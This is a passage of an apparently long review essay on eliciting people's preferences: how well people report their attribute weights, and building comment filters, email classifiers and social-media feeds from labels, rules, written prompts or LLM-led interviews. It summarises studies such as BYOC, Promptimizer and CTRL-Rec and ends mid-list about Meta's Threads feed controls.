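Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about people's self-knowledge in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants chose between two imaginary homes to rent, described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. After making 100 such choices, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale. Another group did the same with real films, described by ratings of attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and had to watch the trailer of one film they chose.

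The researchers also worked out from the 100 choices what each person had cared about. The basic model gives each home a value:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the home's score on one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person puts on that attribute, from −1 to 1. The person is more likely to choose a home with a higher total, so a computer can search for the weights that best fit the person's choices. Morris and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each person's nine fitted weights and the nine weights that person had reported.

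Only 40% of participants chose by adding up nine weighted scores. The others took shortcuts. Some went by a single attribute, some treated everything they cared about as equally important, and some noticed only which home was better on each attribute, not by how much. The researchers fitted models of these shortcuts too, alone and in combination. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone added up weighted scores, which probably made people look worse at explaining their choices than they were.

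The average correlations between fitted and reported weights were high, especially for homes, which Morris and colleagues tested twice:

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Only each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

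The lower rows matter because about half the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, and it is easy to remember which one. People could also score well by knowing what they had ignored. Removing these advantages lowers the figures but doesn't change the overall conclusion much, at least for homes. People were worse at identifying their method of choosing. Between 35% and 47% described it fully correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

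These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction, made by three of them, was 0.80.

Participants might have remembered their choices and worked out their reasons from those, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. To test this, the researchers recruited 421 observers in addition to the 723 people who made choices. Each observer saw all the choices of one earlier participant and guessed that person's weights, earning more money for a better guess. The people who had made the choices still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so they evidently knew something about themselves that their choices didn't show. Morris and colleagues think these people were probably directly aware of how they chose, but can't rule out that they drew on memories of earlier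 choices outside the experiment.

Observers who saw 100 examples and no explanation could work out a good deal of what a stranger valued in homes (a correlation of about 0.63). They did worse with films (about 0.32), so the person's own account added more there.

People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues found no trait that reliably predicted it, not even how much insight people thought they had into themselves.

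### What the list leaves out

Morris and colleagues named all nine attributes for participants on every trial, and again when asking how much weight they gave each one, so participants never had to come up with the words themselves. The experiment shows that people often know how much a named attribute matters to them, which is different from knowing which attributes to name.

The list was also complete, because the imaginary homes had only the qualities in the table. A real flat might appeal to someone because of the light in the hallway, or because it reminds them of their grandmother's. If Nisbett and Wilson had asked shoppers to weigh softness, colour and thickness, the shoppers could have done so without mentioning shelf position. A list would have helped the students choosing posters only if somebody had thought to include atmosphere.

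Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of attributes that aren't listed for them in a table. The lower figure for films could be a sign of this, since plot quality is less definite than the size of a home. It could also be a measurement problem, because real films with good plots often have good dialogue too, and when two attributes go together, it's hard to tell from someone's choices which one they care about. Before they reported any weights, participants described in their own words how they had chosen. Those descriptions would be a better test of an articulation gap than the weights, but Morris and colleagues didn't analyse them in the paper.

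The experiments also differed in timing. The participants choosing homes explained themselves after their last choice, when the explanation could no longer affect what they chose, while the students wrote their reasons before choosing a poster. The two results are therefore compatible. People can be good at reporting the weights they have just used on a list of attributes, and still talk themselves into the wrong poster when they have to come up with the attributes themselves.

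### Asking for weights or working them out from ratings

Market researchers have compared these two ways of learning what people want for decades, because they need to predict which products will sell. In a self-explicated model, customers state their preferences directly, in effect writing a specification with numbers in it. Someone looking for a flat might give a large flat 10 points and a small one 4, a quiet street 10 and a busy one 2, and then say that size accounts for 30% of the decision and quiet for 70%. A large flat on a busy street scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, and a small flat on a quiet street scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2.

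In conjoint analysis, customers instead rate or choose between whole products, such as a large flat on a busy street for a certain rent, and the researcher infers the weights statistically. The advantage is that people have to make trade-offs. Someone asked directly can say that space, quiet and low rent are all very important, but they have to choose between them when no flat has all three.

The drawback is that it takes many ratings. With nine attributes at three levels each, the simplest model has 19 unknowns, two for each attribute and one for the starting point. A customer who rates 20 flats has given only one more rating than there are unknowns, so a few careless ratings can badly distort the weights.

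Hybrid methods combine stated preferences with preferences inferred from people's judgments of whole products. Srinivasan and Park (1997), in *Surprising Robustness of the Self-Explicated Approach to Customer Preference Structure Measurement*, examined one in which people first state their preferences on every attribute and then rate whole products that vary only on the attributes they care about most. The researchers then combine the weights from both steps. Surprisingly, the stated preferences alone predicted slightly better than the combination, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

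Description worked well here, which fits what Morris and colleagues found about homes. But both results depend on somebody having already listed the attributes. Making such a list is reasonable for flats and can openers. It's much harder for jokes or prose, where a list such as "clear, original, funny" leaves out most of what makes one piece better than another.

### Which reasons for a failed description hold up

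People sometimes don't know why they like something, but Nisbett and Wilson overstated how often this happens. When the possible causes are obvious, many people know roughly how much each one mattered. Not knowing is a bigger problem when the cause is something nobody would think to mention, such as an item's position on a shelf.

The difficulty of finding words looks more serious. It is the most natural explanation of why students wrote in favour of cat posters when they preferred Monet. The homes experiment doesn't count against this explanation, because the researchers supplied the words, but it does suggest that a system could offer people a list of attributes and ask how much each one matters, instead of asking them to describe their taste from nothing. The list would have to include the right attributes, but it should probably be short, because evaluating every attribute seems to have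 made students worse at choosing courses.

The evidence is mixed on whether people form preferences only when asked. The poster students changed their choices after a few minutes of writing. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues studied people who had accepted a swapped face as their own choice, and Wu reports that the new preference carried over into later choices. But if people made up all their preferences on the spot, the students would have had no earlier taste to return to and less reason to regret choosing the cat posters. It seems more likely that they had a fairly stable taste, which a short exercise could disturb for a while.

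These experiments provide little evidence about unforeseen cases. The people choosing homes saw the same nine attributes a hundred times, and nobody asked them to apply their weights to an unfamiliar kind of home, such as a houseboat.

Better self-knowledge also won't stop writers and readers from misunderstanding each other. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that asking people to label the same answers again wouldn't expose such misunderstandings, because someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" can do so consistently.

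## A comment filter built three ways: by labels, by rules and by prompts

Someone choosing a poster or a rental home makes one decision at a time, but a comment filter makes thousands while its owner is away. The owner's labels, rules or prompts therefore have to cover comments the owner has never seen. Wang and colleagues compared these three ways of building a filter in a study of 37 students who had no programming experience.

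Each student imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. The comments were real and came from *The Young Turks*, a left-leaning news show, and the researchers chose them so that an automatic detector rated about half as toxic. After labelling the 100 held-out comments, each student spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order:

- The label tool showed comments for the student to mark "remove" or "keep", and trained a small classifier on the marks.
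- The rule tool removed comments that contained certain words. A rule could require words from two lists at once, such as insults and names of political parties, and could have an exception. A language model suggested similar words to add.
- The prompt tool sent GPT-4 the student's description of what to remove. Students could add example comments to the description.

The students had quite different tastes. On half of the held-out comments, at most 75% of the students agreed on whether to remove the comment, so no single filter could have suited everyone.

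### Higher F1 with the same accuracy

Prompts produced the best filters by F1, beating labels by 0.141 and rules by 0.105. Their recall was 0.205 higher than with labels and 0.232 higher than with rules, while their precision didn't differ significantly from either. But accuracy was practically the same for all three tools, with average differences of 0.004 or less.

It may seem odd that a filter can catch many more unwanted comments without becoming more accurate. With an average of 35 unwanted comments in every 100, a recall advantage of 0.205 over labels means catching about seven more of them. If accuracy stays the same, the filter must also be removing about seven more comments that the student wanted to keep. These made-up figures show how it works:

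| | Label filter | Prompt filter |
|---|---|---|
| Comments removed | 24 | 38 |
| Unwanted comments among them | 12 | 19 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Whether the second filter is better depends on the user. One student, P13, would rather lose a harmless post than see a bad one, because there is always more to read. P12 worried about ending up in an echo chamber and wanted to know what even "really crazy people" were saying, so P12 might well prefer the filter with the lower F1.

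The label filters' classifier gave each comment a probability, and the cut-off for removal may also have been too high. A lower one would have raised recall. AUC would show whether the classifier was worse at separating unwanted comments from the rest or just had the wrong cut-off, but the researchers used accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which all depend on the cut-off.

Prompts had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching 95% of their best F1 within about five minutes on average. Students looked at 53 comments while writing prompts, compared with 133 while labelling and 127 while writing rules. Seeing fewer comments matters to people who want a filter so they can avoid reading abuse.

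### Which tool suited which wish

When the students ranked the tools for use in real life, no tool ranked significantly higher than the others. Among the thirteen students who gave interviews, the tool each found easiest depended largely on how well they could already say what they wanted.

Labelling suited students with unclear preferences. One of them, P2, lacked "a holistic view about what were the alarming comments" and trusted the algorithm to find the pattern. P2 found writing prompts "almost more tiring", and kept spotting small things to fix and then having to test the prompt again.

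The label tool annoyed students who knew what they wanted but had no way to state it. P10 wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find enough of them to label. P13 asked what would happen if all the comments they removed mentioned Texas. The classifier could indeed learn to remove comments about Texas, just as a model trained on the stocking shoppers' choices could learn shelf position.

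Prompts suited wishes that were clear and general. P6 pointed out that a rule might need a thousand words where a prompt to the language model needed only ten. Rules suited narrow topics. After a bombing, for example, P1 would use them to block a short list of words about that event, whereas a prompt could also remove comments about similar events.

### Why the prompts stopped improving

After the first few minutes, students made fewer and fewer changes to their prompts. When they did change something, they tended to add another category of unwanted comment. Making an existing category more specific would have improved precision, but they found it harder.

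Often the problem was one of degree. P13 couldn't get GPT-4 to distinguish calling someone a fool from an attack that could do real harm. P8 couldn't get it to separate threats from comments that merely used the word "shoot", a serious problem when the video is about gun control. Both students could presumably tell such comments apart when they read them, but they couldn't find a description that let GPT-4 do the same.

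Some students then fell back on the other two methods. They put lists of insults into their prompts, or pasted in comments that the filter had misjudged. Four of them included more than five examples. W6 liked using examples because they captured ideas that weren't tied to specific words. But this didn't always work. P1 pasted in an unwanted comment and GPT-4 still let it through. P3's filter, which was supposed to remove harmful descriptions, removed "Jessica is the best".

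Better wording would not have solved all of these problems. P7 wanted to remove irrelevant comments, but GPT-4 was given only the comments and no information about the video. The researchers had also given up some quality for speed. In a pilot, they asked GPT-4 about each comment several times and took the majority answer, but people often had to wait more than five minutes, so in the final tool they asked only once.

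The model dates from 2023, and a current one would probably not object to Jessica. But language models are still sensitive to how a task is set up. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) finds that a model can give the same labels every time a task is repeated, yet give different overall results when the researcher chooses another reasonable design. The results varied by up to about 5.7 percentage points for models and 3.3 for people. No model could work out from general knowledge alone where P13 draws the line between rudeness and harm.

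### Words against examples, or a large model against a small one?

This experiment doesn't test whether words work better than examples. GPT-4 had already learned fairly well what a personal attack is before any student typed the phrase, whereas the label classifier had only a few minutes of labels from which to learn what counts as removable. The prompts could also contain examples, so they weren't purely written instructions.

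The experiment does show that prompting GPT-4 was usually the better choice for someone with 15 minutes and the tools of 2023. Comparing words with examples would require giving the same model a description from one student and labels from another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they paired each method with its usual technology and didn't try other combinations.

The time limit could have hurt labels too, since their recall was still rising slowly at the end. But prompts' lead in F1 shrank only from 0.159 at ten minutes to 0.141 at fifteen, so labels were not close to catching up.

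### Standards that change during labelling

People also change their minds while they are labelling, a weakness of labels that a better classifier would not fix. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, called this "concept evolution". A person marking web pages as "travel" or "not travel" may start with holidays in mind, then come across a page for a passport office and have to decide what "travel" means.

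Suppose a user labels 100 comments, ten of them sarcastic. The user removes the first six sarcastic comments, then decides that sarcasm is harmless and keeps the other four. A classifier that gives every label equal weight will probably continue to remove sarcastic comments, because the user removed 60% of those in the training data.

Kulesza and colleagues proposed a solution in which people sort items into groups as they label them, and can tag, move, merge or split the groups later. Someone could put all the passport offices together and change the decision for the whole group at once. People who used this method labelled more consistently.

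*Who Validates the Validators?* describes much the same thing, which it calls criteria drift, among people who write criteria as well as grade items. The developers in that study loosened existing criteria, and also added new ones after seeing new kinds of bad output. One developer twice gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not thinking it was bad. When researchers tell people to label consistently, as they often do, the labels look tidier, but some record opinions the labeler no longer holds.

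*Who Validates the Validators?* gives a reason to doubt that people's standards settle down if they grade for long enough. The developers were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced, and a new model would produce something else. One developer remarked that people know a bad output when they see it, which reminded the researchers of Justice Stewart's "I know it when I see it" in an obscenity case.

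It's also unclear whether people's later standards are better than their earlier ones. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people to write criteria for a chatbot's answers, first from the question alone and then after reading three answers. At first, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable, but after reading the answers they wrote an average of 4.2 each. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after reading an answer that recommended it. She presumably already had a low opinion of that diet and hadn't thought to mention it until the answer reminded her.

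In other cases, people seem to have asked for more of what they had just seen. After reading an answer that began by saying a product was a poor choice, one dietitian added a criterion that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is refinement or overfitting to the answers shown. It's probably some of both. Someone who reads three very similar answers before writing a description may just describe those answers.

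### How much do labels move?

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies antithesis in research papers, and its two annotators could label an item "annoying", among other labels, which is a judgment of taste. Without telling them, the researchers showed each annotator 80 items twice. One gave the same label both times for 61 items, and the other did so for 67. Of the changed labels, seven of the first annotator's and two of the second's were changes into or out of "annoying".

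That's fairly stable, but the second annotator also called more items annoying in a batch labelled on a different day. Among papers from 2026, the share labelled annoying rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches but stayed flat within each one. A filter trained on one day's labels could therefore be noticeably stricter than one trained on another's.

Inconsistent labels can also come from boredom. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labelled 200 images of ordinary objects, and identifies 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points in the second half. These images have right answers, so a change in taste can't explain the fall, and some of the 18 seem to have stopped paying attention. Comments have no right answer, so a bored labeller and one who has changed their mind look the same in the data. Asking again the next day would help tell them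 apart, since someone who has changed their mind should stick to the new answer.

Written descriptions have this problem too, but they are easier to update once a person notices the change. The user who has stopped minding sarcasm can delete one line. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that when a definition of harmful content changes, human raters need expensive retraining, whereas a language model reads the new version with every conversation. But people don't always notice that their tastes have changed. P12, in the comment-filter experiment, thought that a steady supply of new labels could follow changes the person wasn't aware of, while a written rule would stay "set in stone". New labels can do this only if the system gives less weight to old ones.

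### Letting a model draft the description

If people find it easier to judge examples than to describe what they want, and easier to correct a description than a set of labels, it makes sense to have a model write the description from examples they have judged. They then only have to judge whether the description is right.

Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano tried a simple version of this in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*. Their system takes an item that an expert has labelled, such as a negative restaurant review, and proposes rules that would give it the same label. One rule marks a review as negative if a language model would complete "Overall, the experience is" with "terrible". The expert accepts or rejects each rule. Across six collections of texts, the system reached a higher F1 with ten questions to the expert than existing label-only methods reached with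 100. An accepted rule labels many items at once, so asking about both rules and labels was worthwhile even if judging a rule took up to nine times as much effort as labelling an item. But people mostly agree on whether a review is negative, so the result is better evidence about efficiency than about personal taste.

### BYOC: questions about each email

Bohra, Verkes and colleagues (2023), in *BYOC*, worked on something more personal, namely which emails matter to someone. BYOC stands for "Build Your Own Classifier", and it works like this:

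1. The user states a purpose, such as separating spam from important emails, and can write a first description of each class.
2. BYOC shows the user one of their emails, and a language model asks three questions about it, one at a time.
3. After the user has answered, the model predicts whether the email is important and explains why. The user gives the correct label and fixes the explanation if necessary.
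4. The model rewrites both descriptions to take account of the answers, and BYOC moves on to the next email.

In the researchers' example, Alice has said that work emails are important and promotions aren't. Her doctor then emails her test results and suggests an appointment. The model generates a question about whether health emails are important, and Alice says yes. It then generates one about whether other appointments are important too, and she says they all are. The new description mentions appointments, so the classifier later marks an email about meeting her university adviser as important, although she never labelled one like it.

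A label on the doctor's email would not have shown whether Alice cared about health, appointments or this particular doctor. The questions settle that, as an interviewer could. They also bring up cases that people forget. One participant said they had led to "further ways to classify the emails that I had initially forgotten".

Thirty people each trained BYOC on ten of their own emails, and the researchers tested it on another ten per person. They also gave GPT-4 the same information in other forms:

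| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy on 300 emails |
|---|---|
| The user's own description | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarised instead of cut off | 71.0% |
| The same, plus the labelled emails | 74.7% |
| The same, plus the user's explanations | 74.7% |
| The same, plus the questions and answers | 76.7% |
| The description written by BYOC | 90.0% |

This is a fairer comparison than the one between comment filters, because GPT-4 did the classifying every time. People's own descriptions worked poorly. About 64% of all the emails in the study were unimportant, so a program that labelled every email unimportant would have scored nearly as high as the first row. Ten labelled emails added 3.7 points, and explaining the labels added nothing.

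The biggest gain, 13.3 points, came from rewriting the answers as a description. Bohra and colleagues think this works because the rewriting keeps what matters in each email and drops the rest. That seems plausible for GPT-4 in 2023, which had to find thirty short answers among ten emails. Current models handle long prompts better, so the rewriting would presumably help them less, though they would still need the answers.

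The 90% figure warrants caution. The researchers worked for Bardeen, which sells the tool, and recruited participants through people they knew. Participants also wrote their own descriptions before using BYOC but labelled their test emails afterwards. If the thirty questions changed their idea of an important email, the labels would reflect the new idea, and the descriptions would look worse than they were when people wrote them.

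Model-written descriptions can also match the examples too closely. When the researchers used BYOC to sort abstracts of research papers by topic, descriptions written by GPT-3.5 gave 74.8% accuracy. Those written by the stronger GPT-4 gave 63.2%, because they were longer and too specific to the abstracts it had seen.

A small model trained on all 300 training emails from the 30 people reached 78.3%. It had thirty times as many labels as any one person supplied, but it applied the same standard of importance to everyone, so its score bears on how personal these judgments are.

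### Promptimizer: choosing between proposed changes

BYOC's questions come while the user is building the classifier. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) focuses more on the later stage, when the filter makes mistakes and its owner wants to fix them. Prompts had stalled at this stage in the comment-filter experiment, which all three researchers had also worked on.

A Promptimizer filter has a general description, a list of criteria for comments to catch, another for comments to leave alone, and four examples. A language model judges every comment five times, in a different order each time, and the filter uses the majority verdict. Promptimizer asks the user to label comments on which the verdicts disagree, because the description is probably unclear about them. A new filter starts from 20 labels.

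When the filter gets something wrong, the user can select the mistake and choose or edit a reason why it is wrong. Alternatively, the model explains why each mistake happened and groups similar ones, and the user picks a group. The model then proposes changes. It may only add a criterion to one of the lists or edit an existing one, so the user can see exactly what would change. Promptimizer tests the proposals on comments the user has already labelled, shows how many mistakes each would fix and how many it would cause, and lets the user choose.

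Those counts address a problem that other designers have also met. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes a tool for programming teachers who check feedback written by a language model. When a teacher corrects one piece of feedback, the tool turns the correction into a criterion for the rest. Teachers had been reluctant to apply a criterion widely because they couldn't tell whether it would work beyond the case they had just corrected. The tool therefore shows them what each criterion matches and lets them add more examples of what should and shouldn't match.

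In the laboratory test of Promptimizer, 16 students each built a filter for political hate speech or for comments about food and culture. They used Promptimizer to improve it over three rounds, while an automatic method improved the same starting filter without any help. All 16 preferred Promptimizer, although they found it fairly demanding, and they thought it had improved their filters more. But the measured results were similar, with precision of 0.717 for Promptimizer and 0.732 for the automatic method, and recall of 0.599 and 0.598.

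The participants may have overrated a filter because they had worked on it, as the researchers acknowledge. But the test could also have missed a real improvement. Participants labelled the 100 held-out comments before building anything, and at least one, E16, later changed some labels on other comments after realising that the filter should not have caught them. A filter that followed E16's new standard would be scored as wrong on any held-out comment whose old label conflicted with it. BYOC's test has the opposite bias, since its users labelled the test emails last. Asking people to label some of the same items before and after building a filter would show how much the timing affects the results.

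Even if the two methods are equally accurate, Promptimizer let users see what their filter was doing and decide which mistakes to fix first. E8, for example, cared more about catching xenophobic and racist comments than merely mean ones, but F1 counts both kinds of mistake equally.

The researchers then built Promptimizer into a tool called Puffin, which ten YouTube creators used for three weeks. The creators made 41 filters, 23 for unwanted comments and 18 for ones they wanted to find, such as video ideas or questions about life in a wheelchair. One creator, P2, had been confident about what to catch until Puffin required labels, and then realized "I myself don't have very clearly formed preferences". How much control creators wanted depended on the filter's purpose. P10 wanted precision for a filter that deletes comments, but was happy with whatever was easiest for one that only collects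 them.

The field study had no comparison group, so it can't show that Puffin's filters were more accurate than a plain prompt. As in the earlier experiment, filters for irrelevant comments worked badly because the model lacked information about what was in the video. The language model cost about $20 to $30 per creator per week. Six of the ten creators wanted to keep using Puffin, and most of the others had few enough comments to read them all themselves.

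## Describing a social media feed, alone or with an interviewer

A comment filter mainly has to recognise what its owner doesn't want, but the owner of a feed also has to describe which posts are worth reading. Anyone can build a feed for Bluesky, and people have made tens of thousands, but most users have never tried. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* identifies the articulation gap as a main reason. People want feeds of their own, but when they describe one they don't foresee choices that will matter to them, such as how much sarcasm a light-hearted feed should contain. They may also overestimate how well they have described it. In a similar effect, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand something until they have to explain it step by step.

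The researchers tested a remedy on 400 people in the US who regularly used X. Each person thought of a few kinds of feed they might enjoy, chose one and described it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two ways of producing a second version. One group answered questions from the language model GPT-5, which acted as an interviewer. The other group wrote a new description alone, with a reminder to consider the feed's use, its topics, how they wanted to feel while reading it, and what to prioritise or avoid.

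Everyone then saw two feeds side by side, one from each of their descriptions, in random order. They rated the top 20 posts in each and said which feed they preferred.

### What the interviewer asks

The interview has three stages:

- Purpose: what the person wants a post to do for them, such as break news or give practical advice.
- Relevance: which topics belong in the feed, especially borderline ones. The interviewer might ask someone who wants gaming news whether to include warnings about online scams.
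- Quality: what the posts should be like. For a feed of opinions about food, one question was how sharp the snark should be.

The model asks one question at a time and usually suggests some answers. After answering, the person marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. At the end, the model writes a full description, which the person can correct.

A language model then applies the description in two passes. The first discards posts that are clearly irrelevant, and the second scores the rest from 0 to 1. When the researchers did both in one pass, a post on a topic the person had ruled out could still score highly because it met their other wishes.

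One participant began by asking for unbiased news from reliable, well-sourced stories. The request didn't mention a country, length or tone, so a long, alarming report about a foreign election could fit it perfectly. The description after the interview was for calm news about the US, with foreign news only when it clearly affected the US. A court ruling summarised in two to four sentences, with some background and a link to a reputable source, would score at least 0.8. An accurate summary that named its source but had no link would score 0.3 to 0.5, and a rumour presented as fact would score 0. Capital letters, too many emojis and too many statistics would also lower the score.

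### Who gained from the interview

| | Interview | Rewriting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the feed from the second version | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the feed from their first description | 29% | 28% |

Feeds did not improve significantly when people rewrote their descriptions by themselves, but the interview brought a significant, though modest, improvement. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in the feed from their first description, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more liked and one fewer disliked.

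The interview helped most when the first description had left out something specific. One person asked for sports scores, injury reports and trade rumours, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which sports they meant, they named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another person wanted to know what was happening in "my community" but didn't say at first that this was northeast Ohio.

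These people could have given this information the first time. It is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, which people could state but don't realise they need to. Labels could also have conveyed it, but slowly, because a person would have to label enough posts for a system to work out that the good ones came from around Cleveland, and a random batch of Bluesky posts would contain very few of those. Much of the failure of written descriptions therefore seems to come from cases people didn't foresee, and a good question can fix that without the person labelling anything.

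A general reminder to think harder was not enough. Many people who rewrote their description alone barely changed it, and some couldn't tell their two feeds apart. One said, "I didn't know what to write at first". The interviewer gave people concrete options to accept or reject, and they often copied its suggestions into their answers. They found being interviewed no more mentally demanding than writing alone, and slightly less frustrating, although some complained about the model's slow replies.

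The questions alone may not have made the difference, because the model also wrote the final description for the interview group, while the other group wrote their own. With BYOC, the email classifier, having a model write the description helped more than the answers did. A third group, whose descriptions the model rewrote without asking questions, would have separated the two effects. Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it.

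The interview may also have changed people's standards. People who were interviewed gave lower ratings to posts from the feed based on their first description than the other group gave to theirs. The researchers think the questions made people more exacting. But everyone saw both feeds together, so posts from the first feed may have looked worse next to better ones.

### When a description becomes too specific

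Some of the people who preferred their first feed found the interview feed repetitive. One had asked for *Star Wars* posts in both versions and got more of them from the first. There weren't enough *Star Wars* posts to fill a feed, so posts that met the person's other, less important wishes filled the rest.

An earlier version of the interviewer had this problem more often. In a study of 102 people, 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred the feed from their first description. One person had asked for positive posts that would help them grow and learn. The interview turned this into a long description focused on fashion, and the person preferred the first feed because it was more positive. People who benefited from the interview were good at telling the model when they had no preference. The researchers later added the step in which people mark how important each answer is, and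 told the model to suggest only kinds of posts likely to exist.

The study and the system had other limitations. The researchers drew every feed from a fixed set of at most 20,000 posts, and a few people got an empty one. The study took a single session of about 40 minutes, so it did not test whether people would still like their feeds a week later. The system scores each post separately, so it can't satisfy someone who wants a feed that is half science and half comedy. Labels on individual posts would not help either. The person would have to judge whole feeds, because the balance depends on all the posts together.

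### Questions compared with labels

None of the 400 people tried labelling posts instead. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had already compared questions with labels in an experiment on online articles. They gave people five minutes to convey what they liked to read, in one of six ways, with about 30 people for each:

- writing a paragraph
- labelling news articles picked at random
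- labelling news articles picked to cover a wide range of subjects
- labelling imaginary articles that GPT-4 made up
- answering yes-or-no questions from GPT-4
- answering open-ended questions from GPT-4

GPT-4 then read whatever the person had supplied and estimated the probability that they would want to read each held-out article. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. For example, if it estimated a 0.8 chance of "yes", it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers measured how much this score improved over the five minutes, so a method did better if it produced useful information early.

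As in the BYOC test, the same model read the words and the labels. Open-ended questions did significantly better than labelling real articles, whether the articles were random or varied. Yes-or-no questions did better than people's own paragraphs, and people found the questions less demanding.

People also overestimated how fully their paragraphs covered their preferences. They initially rated this at 5.3 on average on a seven-point scale, but lowered it to 3.9 after seeing the test articles, evidently because the articles included cases they hadn't thought of.

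However, five minutes is a short time for labeling, and GPT-4 only read the labels as text, whereas a system could train on them. The advantage of questions was also smaller and less certain when Li and colleagues measured it by AUC. The result is good evidence that questions are a quick way to start, but we can infer little from it about someone who is willing to label hundreds of articles over several months.

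*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses the same task with about 40 people per method, but tests the model on 15 comparisons between articles. With comparisons, a model can no longer raise its score by guessing that a person says yes to most things.

### Using a written feed for more than a day

*Bonsai* provides some evidence about what happens after the first session. Its 15 participants, all but one of them academics, used their feeds for 6 to 25 days (median 11). Bonsai turns a description into three lists that the user can edit: sources, topics to include, and topics to limit. A language model then scores posts from the chosen sources.

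Participants built 36 feeds and were often pleased with what they could do with words. P13 followed researchers who also posted about politics, and wanted to see only their posts about research. P13's written description filtered out the politics, which following or blocking accounts can't do.

Seven people checked 60 posts each against the users' instructions. They judged 70% to be relevant, 16% irrelevant, and 7% to be posts that Bonsai should have excluded. These figures measure how well the feeds followed the instructions, but a feed can do that and still not interest the person who wrote them.

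Maintaining a feed took work, and participants differed in whether they thought it worthwhile. Four put in a lot of effort and were glad they had. Five made few changes because the first version was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built another. P13 said, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control".

Some tastes remained hard to describe. P6 tried to ask for posts that suited their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". An interviewer could ask P6 whether they prefer puns or sarcasm, but the answer would still fit many jokes that P6 doesn't find funny.

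Other participants knew what they wanted but didn't want to write it down. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when other people had to live through it. P1 was uneasy about choosing which news to see, though they knew their ordinary feeds were already an echo chamber. Better questions wouldn't help these participants and might make them more uncomfortable. Pressing "show less" on a few posts would let them act on the same preference without stating it.

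### Adding a request to an ordinary recommender

P13 suggested combining a written description with a feed that learns from behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a system of this kind. Ordinary recommenders predict how likely a person is to like an item, comment on it and so on, and add these predictions up with different weights. CTRL-Rec adds one more term:

score = engagement score + w × match with the written request

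Suppose someone asks for thoughtful history videos. A clip of two politicians shouting has an engagement score of 0.8 and a match score of 0.1 for the request. A long video about the Hanseatic League has an engagement score of 0.3 and a match score of 0.9. If w is 0.5, the clip ranks higher, by 0.85 to 0.75. If w is 1, the history video ranks higher, by 1.2 to 0.9. The platform would normally choose w, which sets how much the request counts, but it could give users a slider. In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues combined the items' positions in the two rankings instead of the raw scores, because this worked better.

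Carroll and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate a large language model's judgments about how well films matched requests, because having the large model compare every request with every item would be far too slow. They collected 220,000 of these judgments for the training. The smaller models turn each request and each film into a list of numbers, and multiplying the two lists together gives the estimated match. The system can prepare the films' lists in advance, so a new request takes very little computing.

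They tested this with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each user began with recommendations based on their own ratings. The users spent eight minutes improving these with filters for genre and decade, and another eight with the same filters plus written requests. On a seven-point scale, they rated how easy it was to express their preferences at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without. They rated their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without.

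But they marked only slightly more of the films as interesting (16% versus 14%), and that difference could be due to chance. So the study is better evidence that people like being able to make requests than that requests find them better films. Filters for genre and decade are also a weak baseline.

Some people used examples in their requests. One asked for films like *Dune* or *The Lord of the Rings*, which conveys a good deal about scale and mood that the person might have struggled to describe. This only works if the system has information about the examples. Any language model's training data includes text about *Dune*, but it won't include a post written this morning, so the user would have to paste that in.

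### What people can ask Threads, Instagram and Facebook for

Meta has now added controls of this sort to three of its apps:

- Threads: Since February 2026, users have been able to write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, such as podcasts. In June, Threads added a private version called "Your Algo", as Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026) reports. A request lasts one, three or seven days, according to a Ukrainian overview by Сизов (2026), *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*.
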